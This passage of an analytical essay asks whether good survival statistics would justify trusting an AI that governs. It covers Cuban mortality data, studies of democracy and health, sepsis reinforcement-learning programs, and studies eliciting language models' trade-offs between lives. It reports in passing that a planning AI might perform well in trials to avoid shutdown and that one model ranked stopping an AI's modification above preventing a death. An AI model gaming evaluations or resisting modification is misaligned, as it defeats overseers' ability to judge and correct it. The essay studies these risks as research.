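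Poor registers can also mislead when nobody is trying to hide anything. In Kyrgyzstan, official registration data showed infant mortality still falling after independence, but *Infant mortality in Kyrgyzstan* (2013) combined several other sources and found that the decline had abruptly stopped. Registers are especially likely to fail during a disaster. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics*, by Mark Tolts, describes how Soviet data collection nearly collapsed in some regions during the famine of 1932–33. When the 1937 census found millions fewer people than Stalin had announced, he suppressed it and had its organisers arrested.

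### Cuba's official record

Cuba reported 461 deaths before the age of one among 116,320 births in 2018, a rate of 4.0 per 1,000 and the lowest in its history, according to OnCuba News' *Cuba repeats in 2018 lowest infant mortality rate in its history* (2019). No other country in the Americas reported a lower rate, though Cuba was poor and its citizens couldn't vote the Communist Party out. This is the most awkward case for the third premise.

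Cuba's infant mortality rate has since more than doubled. It rose from 7.1 deaths per 1,000 births in 2024 to 9.9 in 2025, according to EFE's *Cuba confirma una mortalidad infantil de 9,9 por mil* (2026). Chile's rate in 2025 was 5.9, and the latest figures for Argentina and Costa Rica were both about 8.5, according to Infobae's *La mortalidad infantil en Cuba se disparó un 147% en siete años* (2026). In Havana, 14.2 of every 1,000 babies died. Cuba's death rate for children under five rose from 9.7 to 12.1 per 1,000 births in one year, according to Infobae's *La mortalidad de menores de cinco años aumentó en Cuba* (2026), which draws on the government's health yearbook.

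Cuba's health ministry blames the rise in infant mortality on the economy, the tightened American embargo, mosquito-borne disease, storms and unfilled posts. The Pan American Health Organization points to power cuts and supply shortages, and the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, links the rise to American sanctions. The Rio Times' *Cuba’s Infant Deaths Jump to 9.9 per 1,000* (2026) found no public data showing how much each cause contributed. But the same party ruled in 2018 and 2025, and Cubans could not remove it in either year. Infant mortality changed a great deal while accountability hardly did, so the rate must depend mainly on other things, such as money, fuel and staff.

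Unlike the Soviet government, Cuba's kept publishing its infant mortality rate as the rate rose. This is to its credit, but officials still chose which numbers to praise. Radio 26's *Cuba* (2026), a state broadcaster's report of the ministry's statement, says that 2025 had the second-lowest number of maternal deaths in the history of Cuban public health. The number was low partly because births had fallen by more than 40% since 2018. Maternal deaths per 100,000 births had risen from 40.6 to 44.1.

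Other official counts are harder to believe. Cuba attributed 55 deaths to the 2025 chikungunya and dengue epidemic, while two organisations critical of the government estimated that there could have been as many as 8,700, according to 14ymedio's *La tasa de mortalidad infantil en Cuba subió casi tres puntos* (2026). The larger number is a statistical estimate and may be much too high. Nobody independent has access to the records that would show which number is closer to the truth.

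### Infant deaths recorded as stillbirths

The infant mortality rate excludes stillbirths, so a doctor who records a death soon after birth as a stillbirth lowers the rate without saving anyone. Late stillbirths and deaths in the first week of life have many of the same causes, so countries with more of one usually have more of the other.

Berdine, Geloso and Powell concluded in *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity* (2018) that Cuban doctors had probably reclassified newborns' deaths as late fetal deaths to meet government targets. They cite a comparison by Gonzalez in which Cuba had about 6 late fetal deaths for each death in the first week of life, while the other countries had between 1.04 and 3.03 (excerpted in Free Market Alternative, *Cuban infant mortality and longevity*, 2026).

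Cuba's official figures for 2004 allow a rough correction. They give about 13 late fetal deaths and 2.13 first-week deaths per 1,000 live births, or 15.1 together, and an infant mortality rate of 5.79. The correction assumes that the 15.1 total is right and that doctors only misclassified some of the deaths.

| Late fetal deaths per first-week death | First-week deaths per 1,000 births | Infant mortality rate |
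|---|---|---|
| 6.1 (as Cuba reported) | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| 3.03 (highest in the European comparison) | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 1.84 (European average) | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| 1.04 (lowest in the European comparison) | 7.4 | 11.1 |

If Cuba's ratio had matched the European average, its rate would have been above Chile's (8) and a little below Costa Rica's (9.4), which is good for a poor country but not extraordinary. The ratio can't prove that anyone deliberately falsified records. But it stayed above 4 in every year from 1996 to 2012, so 2004 was not an outlier. Late abortions shouldn't explain the high ratio, because Cuba's official definitions exclude them from fetal deaths.

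Counting late fetal and early neonatal deaths together removes the incentive to record one as the other. By that measure, Cuba had 15.1 deaths per 1,000 live births in 2004, more than twice the European average of about 6.6. Overseers of a governing AI could ask for the same total, ideally from midwives who don't report to the AI.

### Coercion and its critics

Berdine, Geloso and Powell also argue that some of the real improvement came from repression. Cuban doctors face penalties if they miss infant mortality targets. The three researchers say doctors therefore pressure women to end risky pregnancies, sometimes perform abortions without clear consent, and confine women in maternity homes to control their behaviour. Preventing births in this way can raise life expectancy, as the previous section described. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Prenatal Health in Cuba* describes the same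 homes more favourably, as temporary care for women who are not gaining enough weight. Both descriptions may be accurate, since some women may want to be there while others can't leave.

They estimate that correcting for both reclassification and pressured abortions would lower Cuban men's life expectancy by 1.46 to 1.79 years. Most of this seems to come from the abortions, since raising the infant mortality rate from 5.8 to 9.0 per 1,000 births removes only about a quarter of a year (0.0032 × 78). Cuba had 72.8 abortions per 100 births, and they assumed that 5% of these were pressured. They offered the 5% as an illustration, not a measurement, and many Cuban women may choose abortion freely because it is legal and cheap.

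Geloso, Berdine and Powell (2020) generalise the case in *Making sense of dictatorships and health outcomes*. They write that "Dictatorships excel at solving univariate problems", meaning that a ruler with enough power can push resources towards a single goal. Cuba had 782 doctors per 100,000 people in 2015, nearly three times the American ratio. They say that Cuba did less well on maternal mortality and healthy life expectancy, which received less attention. They also cite an estimate that Cuba would be more than 30% richer without the revolution, and the anthropologist Katherine Hirschfeld, who learned from interviews that doctors had to report possible dissent. In their view, other countries can't copy Cuba's health results without its repression.

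Poverty can also improve some survival figures, in ways few people would thank a government for. The Mises Institute's *Don't Trust Cuban Health Care Statistics*, an advocacy article, quotes examples from the 2018 paper. Cuba has 55.8 cars per 1,000 people, compared with a Latin American average of 267, so fewer Cubans die on the roads. During the food shortages of the 1990s the obesity rate halved, which probably contributed to a fall in deaths from diabetes, heart disease and stroke.

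*The virtues of repression* (2018), a reply to Berdine, Geloso and Powell, accepts that Cuba used coercive policies and may have manipulated data. It argues that Cuban health is still excellent by global standards after their corrections, and that the government kept its promises on health care, education, food and housing while violating civil and political rights. This is a fair response to anyone who thinks the whole record is fake. It also strengthens the case against the third premise, because it describes a government that kept people healthy while denying them political freedom.

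The claim that good health requires repression is weaker. According to the critics, Costa Rica, a stable democracy since the middle of the 20th century, did better than Cuba on maternal mortality and healthy life expectancy. All three critics favour free markets, and two worked at a university institute devoted to them. That is a reason to check their figures, but their politics do not affect the ratio of fetal to newborn deaths.

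### What Cuba would have been like without the revolution

Cuba's life expectancy rose from roughly 32 years in 1900 to about 62 on the eve of Fidel Castro's health reforms. McGuire and Frankel's *Mortality Decline in Cuba, 1900-1959* attributes the rapid fall in death rates largely to many poor people's access to health care, even though historians often describe the governments of the time as corrupt and neglectful. So Cuba had good survival figures under bad or indifferent rulers even before the 1959 revolution.

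To estimate the revolution's effect on survival, economists have compared Cuba with a "synthetic Cuba", a weighted average of other countries. They choose the weights so that the average matches Cuba's survival figures before the revolution, then compare the two afterwards. The reliability of the estimate depends on how close the match is, and the method assumes that nothing else made Cuba diverge from those countries.

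Two studies compared infant mortality in Cuba with that of a synthetic Cuba, a weighted average of other countries, and reached different results. Bologna Pavlik and Geloso (2018), in *The Cuban Revolution and Infant Mortality*, found that the revolution at first raised infant mortality, which then partly returned to its earlier trend. The return came after Soviet aid began, but from a second comparison, at the time the aid ended, they concluded that the aid had not mattered much. Mellace and Spruk (2026), in *Long-term health and human capital effects of massive investments in public health*, found that infant mortality was 15 to 29% lower than in their synthetic Cuba and stayed lower for six decades. They also found a gain in life expectancy that peaked at 6.2 years in 1980 and shrank to 2.8 by 2020.

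Mellace and Spruk's percentages may be wrong because their table seems to list logarithms of infant mortality as deaths per 1,000 births. It puts Cuban infant mortality just before the reforms at about 4.8, but they also say that about 100 of every 1,000 rural babies died at the time. If the values are logarithms, the average gap of 0.84 means a rate 57% lower (e⁻⁰·⁸⁴ is about 0.43), rather than the 15% they report. They are probably right about the direction of the difference for their chosen comparison, but its size is unclear.

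The choice of comparison countries also matters a good deal. Their synthetic Cuba for infant mortality is 62% El Salvador, 27% the United States and 11% Venezuela, while the one for life expectancy is mostly Paraguay and Uruguay. Data files from Geloso and Bologna Pavlik (2020) show separate comparisons with Latin American and with rich countries. The revolution also brought a literacy campaign, land reform and the emigration of many wealthy families, so even a perfect comparison would not isolate the effect of the health service. Disputes like this about an AI steward would be at least as hard to settle, because few countries would resemble one that an AI governed.

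### Elections and adult deaths

Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019) compared 170 countries in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, which avoids relying on one unusual case. They looked mainly at adults because most earlier research had covered only children or life expectancy at birth.

One study compared 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000 with a synthetic version of each, built from 55 countries that remained autocracies throughout. It measured life expectancy at age 15 and left out deaths from HIV, because foreign donors paid for HIV treatment in democracies and autocracies alike. After ten years, life expectancy in the new democracies was on average 3% higher than in their synthetic versions. For someone with 55 years left, that is about 1.7 more years.

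They then measured each country's "democratic experience" by adding up its yearly democracy scores since 1900, with older years counting slightly less. Within countries, democratic experience explained 22% of the variation in death rates from heart disease and strokes, compared with 12% for income per person. It explained 18% for transport injuries but only 3% for HIV and 4% for malaria and neglected tropical diseases. A likely reason is that donors fund much of the prevention and treatment of infections in poor countries, but don't insist on decades of treatment for high blood pressure or enforcement of speed limits, which both require a working state. Governments with more democratic experience also spent more on health, even though their economies had not grown faster.

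The democracy score combines the right to vote, free and fair elections, elected officials, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Bollyky and colleagues removed each one in turn and repeated the analysis. Without free and fair elections, the score's association with deaths from noncommunicable diseases, heart disease, transport injuries and tuberculosis was no longer statistically significant. Removing any of the other four did not have this effect.

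This suggests that governments look after adults better when voters can dismiss them, but the test is less decisive than it sounds. The threshold was a p-value below 0.01, meaning less than a 1% chance of so strong an association if there were really none. With elections left out, the p-value was 0.497 for noncommunicable diseases overall, so that association vanished. For heart disease it was 0.052, so a fairly strong association remained but missed the strict threshold.

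The 3% estimate has weaknesses too. The 15 countries had to stay democratic until at least 2015, which excludes transitions that failed. Such a sample would miss a case like Russia, where men lost five years of life expectancy in three years. The gain also began in the first year, at 0.3%, though new hospitals and tobacco laws take longer than a year to save lives. Perhaps the countries that became democracies were already on a better path in ways the comparison did not capture. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can assign democracy to countries at random and that other causes may remain.

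### Autocracies whose people live longer

Bollyky and colleagues begin with evidence against a link between democracy and better health. Life expectancy rose by ten years or more in Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda between 1996 and 2016, though all four ranked in the bottom third of the world for democracy and held elections that the opposition could not win. In 2016 they were among the two dozen largest recipients of foreign aid for health.

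In 2017 President Paul Kagame of Rwanda won re-election with 98.7% of the vote. A former Rwandan health minister answered critics by saying that the true measure of democracy was "education, health, and security for the people", not elections. This is the argument for trusting an AI steward, applied to a president. Millions of people are alive because of Rwanda's health gains. But the gains are measured from 1996, two years after the genocide, so part of them was recovery, and part of the credit belongs to foreign donors. The minister's measure also covers how well people are looked after but not whether they can remove their rulers. By that measure, Cuba's low infant mortality in 2018 would have made it a leading democracy of the Americas.

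### Newer studies and findings of no effect

Later research mostly agrees that democracy helps children as well. *Democracy Matters for Child Health* (Hoops, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared democracy scores with deaths of girls under five in 173 countries from 1975 to 2021. Each extra point for rights, on a scale of 100, was associated with two fewer deaths per 1,000 births, the strongest association among the four parts of democracy examined.

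That effect is too large to accept as it stands. Ten points would mean 20 fewer deaths per 1,000, when the world average in 2021 was only 25. Vaccines and better medicine spread over the same decades as democracy, so the estimated effect of democracy could easily include theirs. The researchers also adjusted for income using only each country's 2021 figure. Their conclusion that child mortality "increases when democracy declines" therefore goes beyond their evidence, which can't show causation.

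Masayuki Kudamatsu compared babies born to the same mothers before and after democratisation in sub-Saharan Africa and found that those born afterwards were less likely to die. Comparing siblings removes many differences between families and countries. Aaron Reeves and Laura Sochas (2022) found that child mortality fell after transitions led by peaceful protest but not after violent ones, so the way a country changes its rulers may matter as much as the system it ends up with.

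At least four studies have found no clear link between democracy and infant or child mortality. In the best known, the political scientist Michael Ross (2006) showed that earlier research had often left out autocracies with missing data, many of which had good health records. Once he included them, democracy made little or no difference to children's survival. He suggested that democracies spend more on health and schools, but that much of the money benefits people who are not poor.

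### Which figures tell accountable rulers from others

Infant and child mortality are poor guides to whether people can hold their rulers to account. Cuba, Rwanda and Ethiopia all reduced them without free elections, with the help of central targets, foreign money or both. They are also the figures that doctors have most obviously learned to adjust. A high rate in a rich country would still be a bad sign, as Sen's cases of failure suggest, but a low rate can occur under almost any kind of government.

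Adult deaths from heart disease, strokes and road accidents are somewhat better evidence of how well a government works, because preventing them takes many institutions working together for decades. Cuba and China, which were famous for good health at low cost, have found these deaths harder to prevent. Cuba's life expectancy was 4.7 years higher than expected for its level of development in 1970, but only 3.5 years higher in 2016. Even so, an average advantage of 3% is weak evidence about any single ruler, since countries differ by far more than that for other reasons.

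Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because voters and journalists would not let a government ignore one. China's famine of 1958–61 killed perhaps 30 million people, while local officials reported record harvests and nobody could contradict them in print. India has had no comparable famine since independence. Yet Jean Drèze and Sen (1989) calculated that because India's death rate in ordinary years was higher than China's, it lost as many extra people about every eight years as the Chinese famine had killed. Elections and newspapers protected Indians from famine but did far less about everyday hunger and disease. An AI that governs could therefore have an excellent record in ordinary years and still lack the checks that would stop it from letting a catastrophe happen.

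The gap in Soviet publication and the dispute over Cuba's epidemic deaths suggest that outsiders' ability to check the figures may be better evidence about a government than the figures themselves. Overseers could treat any delay, changed definition or missing table in a steward's statistics as a warning, and send their own people to count births and burials in a sample of towns.

An AI steward could also remove the one advantage that democracies seem to have in ordinary years. Elections probably help adults by forcing governments to notice neglected patients and spend money on them. A steward that monitored everyone's blood pressure, delivered pills and drove cars would know who was ill without hearing from voters. Deaths from heart disease and road accidents would fall whether or not anyone could remove it from power.

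## AI systems trained or tested on keeping people alive

No AI governs a society, so researchers can't compare AI governments the way they have compared democracies with autocracies. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have trained programs to keep patients alive and compared deaths with and without AI on the ward. Others have asked language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose whose lives to save.

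### A program rewarded for survival

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, the severe form, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. If a patient's blood pressure stays low, doctors give vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and fluids through a drip, but they still disagree about how to balance the two.

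In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a program that learned this balance from the records of intensive care patients. It used reinforcement learning, a method that finds the series of actions with the highest expected score. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021), which rebuilt the program, gives the recipe:

1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour steps, and sort the measurements at each step into 750 groups of similar patients, called states.
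2. Sort the doses of fluid into five levels and the doses of vasopressor into five, which makes 25 possible treatments.
3. Count how often patients in each state who got each treatment moved to each of the other states, survived or died.
4. Give +100 for survival and −100 for death, and work backwards to find the treatment with the highest expected score in each state.

If 80% of patients in some state survive after a low dose and 70% after a high one, the low dose scores 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 and the high dose scores 40, so the program recommends the low dose. For earlier states, it uses the scores of the states that patients reach next. For each treatment a, it multiplies P(s′ | s, a), the share of patients in state s who moved to state s′ after that treatment, by V(s′), the value of s′, and adds the results for all s′. The value of s is the highest of the 25 treatments' totals.

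For the AI Clinician, survival meant being alive after 90 days. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended this choice by pointing to trials in which treatment improved patients' blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but worsened their long-term survival. They added that experienced doctors warn their juniors against "making the numbers look good". This is a strong reason to prefer survival to such measurements. But a program that scores +100 for anyone alive on day 90 gives the same score to a patient who fully recovers and one left in a vegetative state, as Darryl Young was.

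The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. According to the summary in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, patients whose actual doses were closest to its advice had the best survival rates, and patients did worse the further their doses were from it.

### Why the sepsis results were hard to check

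The AI Clinician had never treated anyone, so its developers had to estimate from old records how patients would have fared under its treatment. The usual method keeps the patients whose doctors did what the program would have done, and gives the others little or no weight. This leaves little usable data. If doctors and the program agree 60% of the time at each step, they agree on all 13 steps of a typical stay in only about 0.13% of cases (0.6¹³), but on all four steps of a short stay in about 13%. The few patients who remain are mostly those who left intensive care early.

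Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured the problem with a sepsis program built in a very similar way. Of 3,855 patients in their test data, only 25 on average counted towards the estimate, and those had stayed 3.7 steps instead of the usual 13. Under one of the standard methods, the policy that scored best was never to give any fluid or vasopressor, because the patients who had received neither were the least ill, so most of them lived.

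The link between matching the AI's advice and survival was no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and both showed the lowest death rates where doctors' doses were closest to the policy's. Sicker patients get larger doses, so almost any policy that mainly recommends small doses will seem to agree with the doctors of healthier patients.

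Because of a gap in its training data, the program tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. With almost no records of such patients receiving minimal treatment, the program scored it above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results. In another experiment, the only action available to the program was putting patients on a breathing tube, and it recommended this far more often than doctors did. The excess disappeared when the researchers gave it other treatments to choose from.

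Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote this critique, which appeared months before their own program. In 2019 Jeter and colleagues criticized the program itself, reporting that in most of their reruns a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method keeps only the healthiest patients when it evaluates such a policy. That is true, but it also shows how badly the method can mislead. They argued that their program was free of this bias because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That rules out the crudest form of the bias, but the estimate for their program could still have rested on a few unusual patients.

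The developers also said they had limited the program to treatments doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, and in the other 237 at most 5% had. They described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to set doses for patients directly.

### Sepsis systems since 2018

Later programs have mostly repeated the pattern. In 2023, *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* reported a policy for giving steroids in sepsis that was associated with fewer deaths than the doctors' decisions, again only in stored records.

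Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a system on doctors. The system compares a patient with the most similar past patients, estimates the risk of death under twelve treatment plans and recommends the plan with the lowest risk. On the records of 6,928 patients, it did better overall than the doctors who had treated them, according to a version of the estimation method that Gottesman and colleagues had criticised. The advantage disappeared in some complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organs.

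The researchers then gave 228 American critical care doctors written descriptions of six complex cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Each doctor saw one kind of advice on five of the cases and no advice on the other.

| What the doctors saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have, by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
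| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice, although the single recommendation came fairly close. Doctors who saw that recommendation made much better decisions than the ones it suggested. When it was poor, many chose a neighbouring dose, and a few wrote that it had made them think harder about the patient. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me". The study measured expert ratings of decisions about imaginary patients, so it can't show whether anyone would have lived longer. Eight years after the AI Clinician, Sivaraman and colleagues still say it is unclear whether such systems would improve decisions in practice.

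### Trials that counted deaths

The evidence is better for simpler systems, which warn doctors and leave the treatment to them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of a program that read patients' electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warned the doctor if a patient seemed likely to die. The researchers randomly assigned 15,965 patients of 39 doctors to have the warnings sent or withheld. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients assigned to have warnings sent had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. That is about one death fewer for every 140 patients. If the groups were equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

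Most of the benefit was among patients whose recordings the program had classed as high-risk. Their risk of death fell by 31%. This makes it more likely that the warnings themselves saved lives. The same doctors treated both groups, so anything they learned from the warnings may also have helped the comparison group and made the measured benefit smaller.

Sarah Rossetti and colleagues (2025) reported a larger effect in a larger trial. The program they tested uses how often and when nurses record observations to predict which patients are getting worse, since worried nurses check more often. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units at two American health systems to use it or not, and followed about 60,900 hospital stays. Patients in the units that used it had a 35.6% lower risk of death. They were also more likely to go to intensive care unexpectedly, which suggests that staff acted on the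 warnings. The reduction in deaths is surprisingly large for a program that only passes on what nurses have already noticed, so other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the exact figure.

Studies without randomisation can easily mislead. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, from January 2026, reported 35% fewer hospital deaths, after adjustment, among patients whose doctors followed up an alert within 24 hours than among those whose doctors did not. By the reported percentages, about 15 patients had a cardiac arrest in the first group and 31 in the second. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would probably be counted in the second group, and staff may also have chosen not to follow up alerts for patients who were already dying. Either would make the alerts look more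 effective than they were.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, sets out the plan for a randomised trial of such a system in several Korean hospitals. The hospitals will start using it one after another in random order, and those still waiting will serve as the comparison. VUNO, a company that sells medical AI, is one of the institutions behind the trial. Publishing the plan before the results at least makes it harder to change the outcome measures afterwards.

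Some estimates of lives saved involve no measured deaths. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, an economic study from 2026, calculates the value of an AI warning system for intensive care that flags 55.1% of the patients it should. Direct evidence that such systems reduce deaths "remains limited", so the study assumes a 15% reduction in deaths among correctly flagged patients, a figure taken from research on specialist doctors and remote monitoring. The study states this assumption, but anyone who sees only the final value might think that researchers had observed the saved lives.

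Trials of language models in medicine rarely count deaths. The review describes one in which 50 doctors worked through standard cases with or without a language model. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with it and 74% without.

The randomised trials are good evidence that a warning system can be useful, and they compare similar groups, which the studies of Cuba and of democracies could not do. They can't show a system's goals. The electrocardiogram program outputs a risk score and does not plan. A system that could plan would have a strong reason to perform well in a trial if its operators would switch it off for failing, so a low death rate in the trial would be little evidence of what it would do afterwards.

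### How language models trade lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure more directly how language models weigh lives. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, because models often favour an option because of its position.

They used thousands of answers to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the chance that the model chooses x over y is Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)], where Φ is the cumulative standard normal curve, which turns a difference into a probability. Random answers would fit this formula badly, but the largest models' answers fitted it well. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with the model preferring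 A to B, B to C and C to A.

To compare lives, the researchers varied how many people each option saved and fitted the curve U = a × ln(N) + b for each country, where U is utility and N is the number of people. If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, then ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln(10) is about 2.3. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had roughly this exchange rate between American and Japanese lives. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. When the outcomes were QALYs for particular individuals, its choices put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

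The curve's shape matters for a ruler at least as much as the national rankings do. Under U = a × ln(N) + b, saving 10 people instead of 1 adds as much utility as saving 1,000 instead of 100. A ruler that followed this formula would treat a disaster that kills 1.1 million people as hardly worse than one that kills a million. A QALY total has its own faults, but it counts the millionth person as much as the first.

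### Whether the trades are real preferences

The question "Which state of the world would you prefer?" is ambiguous. It could mean "whom would you save?" or "which piece of news would you rather hear?", and news that one group has been saved doesn't imply that the other group died. When a critic reran part of the experiment with each option stating who would be saved and who would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. Mazeika replied that the original wording was meant to compare states of the world, and that the rates also came much closer to one when models could reason before answering.

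Forcing a model to choose between lives may create the preference being measured. When researchers let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, it consistently treated lives as equal regardless of nationality. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested surveys of models' cultural values more generally and found that the results depend heavily on the evaluation's design.

Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, applied a similar method to newer models and again found very unequal rates. The rates for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" differed widely, although both phrases refer to the same people. At least some of these rates therefore reflect the tone of a phrase in the training text more than any judgment about who should live.

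The most careful test is *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026). It gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices during five tasks: answering the bare question, writing a news article, writing a Reddit post, writing a school essay and writing a video script. The models could reason first. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, so saving lives stayed above receiving money and nuclear war stayed near the bottom. The exchange rates between outcomes changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude it was 3.68 times. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a life nearly doubled between tasks.

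Choices about human lives were among the least stable. When Claude was writing a school essay, its choices ranked stopping a modification of an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. They did so in no region when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it was asked the question on its own. The study covers only five models and English prompts, but its main result probably applies beyond them, since the shifts appeared in models from three countries.

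*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) adds to the doubts. It tested whether models' choices fit any consistent ranking of seven moral principles, comparing them in all 21 pairs. Only GPT-5.2 came close, and not in every set of scenarios. This result does not directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, whose outcomes included many easy comparisons, such as money against debt. Conflicts between principles are harder and probably closer to what a government faces.

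*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked five models what an extra hour of waiting is worth in different countries. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 gave values from under $1 to $25 or more, while the other three mostly stayed below $10. Answers from several models varied so much between runs that the paper warns against treating the patterns as definitive. Economists also value time by local wages, so the models might have learned this from them. An AI that used these values to decide where to build clinics would favor richer countries.

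### Comparing models' judgments with people's

Kazuhiro Takemoto (2024) gave four language models, including GPT-4, dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Like people, the models mostly spared humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but they were often more uncompromising. If 60% of people would spare the younger person, a model that always does so matches the majority but doesn't reflect the views of the other 40%.

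Models also do badly at reflecting differences between countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tested whether the strength of models' trade-offs varies between countries as people's does. Across 864 comparisons between pairs of countries, the agreement was 0.086, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Mistral Large did best at 0.315. The models disagreed with each other most about age, a subject on which the designers of DALYs changed their minds.

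In medicine, *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on conflicts between four principles of medical ethics. All 11 put justice, meaning equal distribution of resources, first, ahead of benefit to the patient. This is nearly the opposite of maximising QALYs. It isn't obviously kinder, since people with a rare and severe disease may need much more than an equal share. The models differed when doing good conflicted with avoiding harm.

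Few researchers seem to have asked models to rate states of health using a time trade-off, as interviewers do with the public. Evidence about disability comes mainly from other tasks. Kate Glazko and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to rank a CV lower when it listed extra awards and memberships connected with disability. Ranking job applicants is very different from deciding whom to rescue, but a system with this bias might also undervalue disabled people's lives.

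A direct and inexpensive test would be to ask a model to value the 102 health states that the British public valued for the new EQ-5D weights, then compare the answers. Researchers would also need answers from people who live in those states, because a model that matched the public exactly would repeat the public's mistakes, such as expecting dialysis patients to be far less happy than they are. They would also have to ask the model during several different tasks, because Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that it might give a health state a weight of 0.7 in a survey and a different weight when setting a hospital budget.

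### From a supervised tool to a ruler

Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis program went wrong where doctors had left no records to show what would happen. A steward would share this problem, because governments make many decisions without such records. No country has let an AI redesign its pension system, so a steward trained on the history of human governments would have to guess the results. It might rate an untried policy highly because the tried ones have known faults.

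The safeguards in these medical studies do not carry over to an AI that governs. The AI Clinician could only choose among 25 treatments that doctors already used, and doctors in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment improved on bad advice before it reached a patient. A system that carried out its own recommendations would have done much worse than those doctors did. A steward might also do much worse once officials stopped checking its orders, even if every earlier trial had shown good results with officials in charge.

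Overseers could still borrow the design of the Korean trial. If a steward proposed changing how a country runs its clinics, overseers could introduce the change district by district in a random order and have independent registrars count the deaths. That would measure the policy's effect on survival far better than a national average could. Overseers could also compare the value of a life implied by the steward's decisions in different ministries, for example by dividing the cost of a road barrier and of a vaccine by the deaths each prevents. Large differences would show that the steward was not applying a consistent value, regardless of its answers when asked.

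## How much a good survival record should raise trust in an AI ruler

Some autocracies have delivered long and healthy lives, so good health figures can't prove that an AI ruler is good. They still count in its favour if a bad ruler would be less likely than a good one to produce them, and a probability calculation can show how much.

Supporters of an AI ruler make a mistake if they argue only that a benevolent ruler would very probably lengthen people's lives. They also need to consider how likely a ruler that isn't benevolent would be to do the same. People made a similar mistake about Sally Clark, whom an English court convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. A medical expert had put the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers at 1 in 73 million, and some newspapers took this for the chance that the deaths were natural. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from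 the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) objected that two murders in one family may be even rarer, and that the jury needed to know how likely the deaths were under each explanation. A court overturned the conviction in 2003.

### Three kinds of ruler

Suppose that, before a steward takes power, people think there is a 40% chance that it is benevolent and able to run a country, a 40% chance that it is able but not benevolent, and a 20% chance that it is not able, whatever its aims. A steward that looks after people only while it benefits from doing so counts as not benevolent.

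Suppose also that the probability of large gains in survival is 0.9 under a benevolent and able steward, 0.7 under one that is able but not benevolent, and 0.1 under one that is not able. For simplicity, assume that survival falls if it doesn't rise a lot. Multiplying each starting belief by the chance of large gains gives 0.36, 0.28 and 0.02, which add up to 0.66. After large gains, the chance that the steward is benevolent and able is 0.36 ÷ 0.66, or about 55%.

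| Kind of steward | Starting belief | Chance of large gains | Belief after large gains | Belief after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
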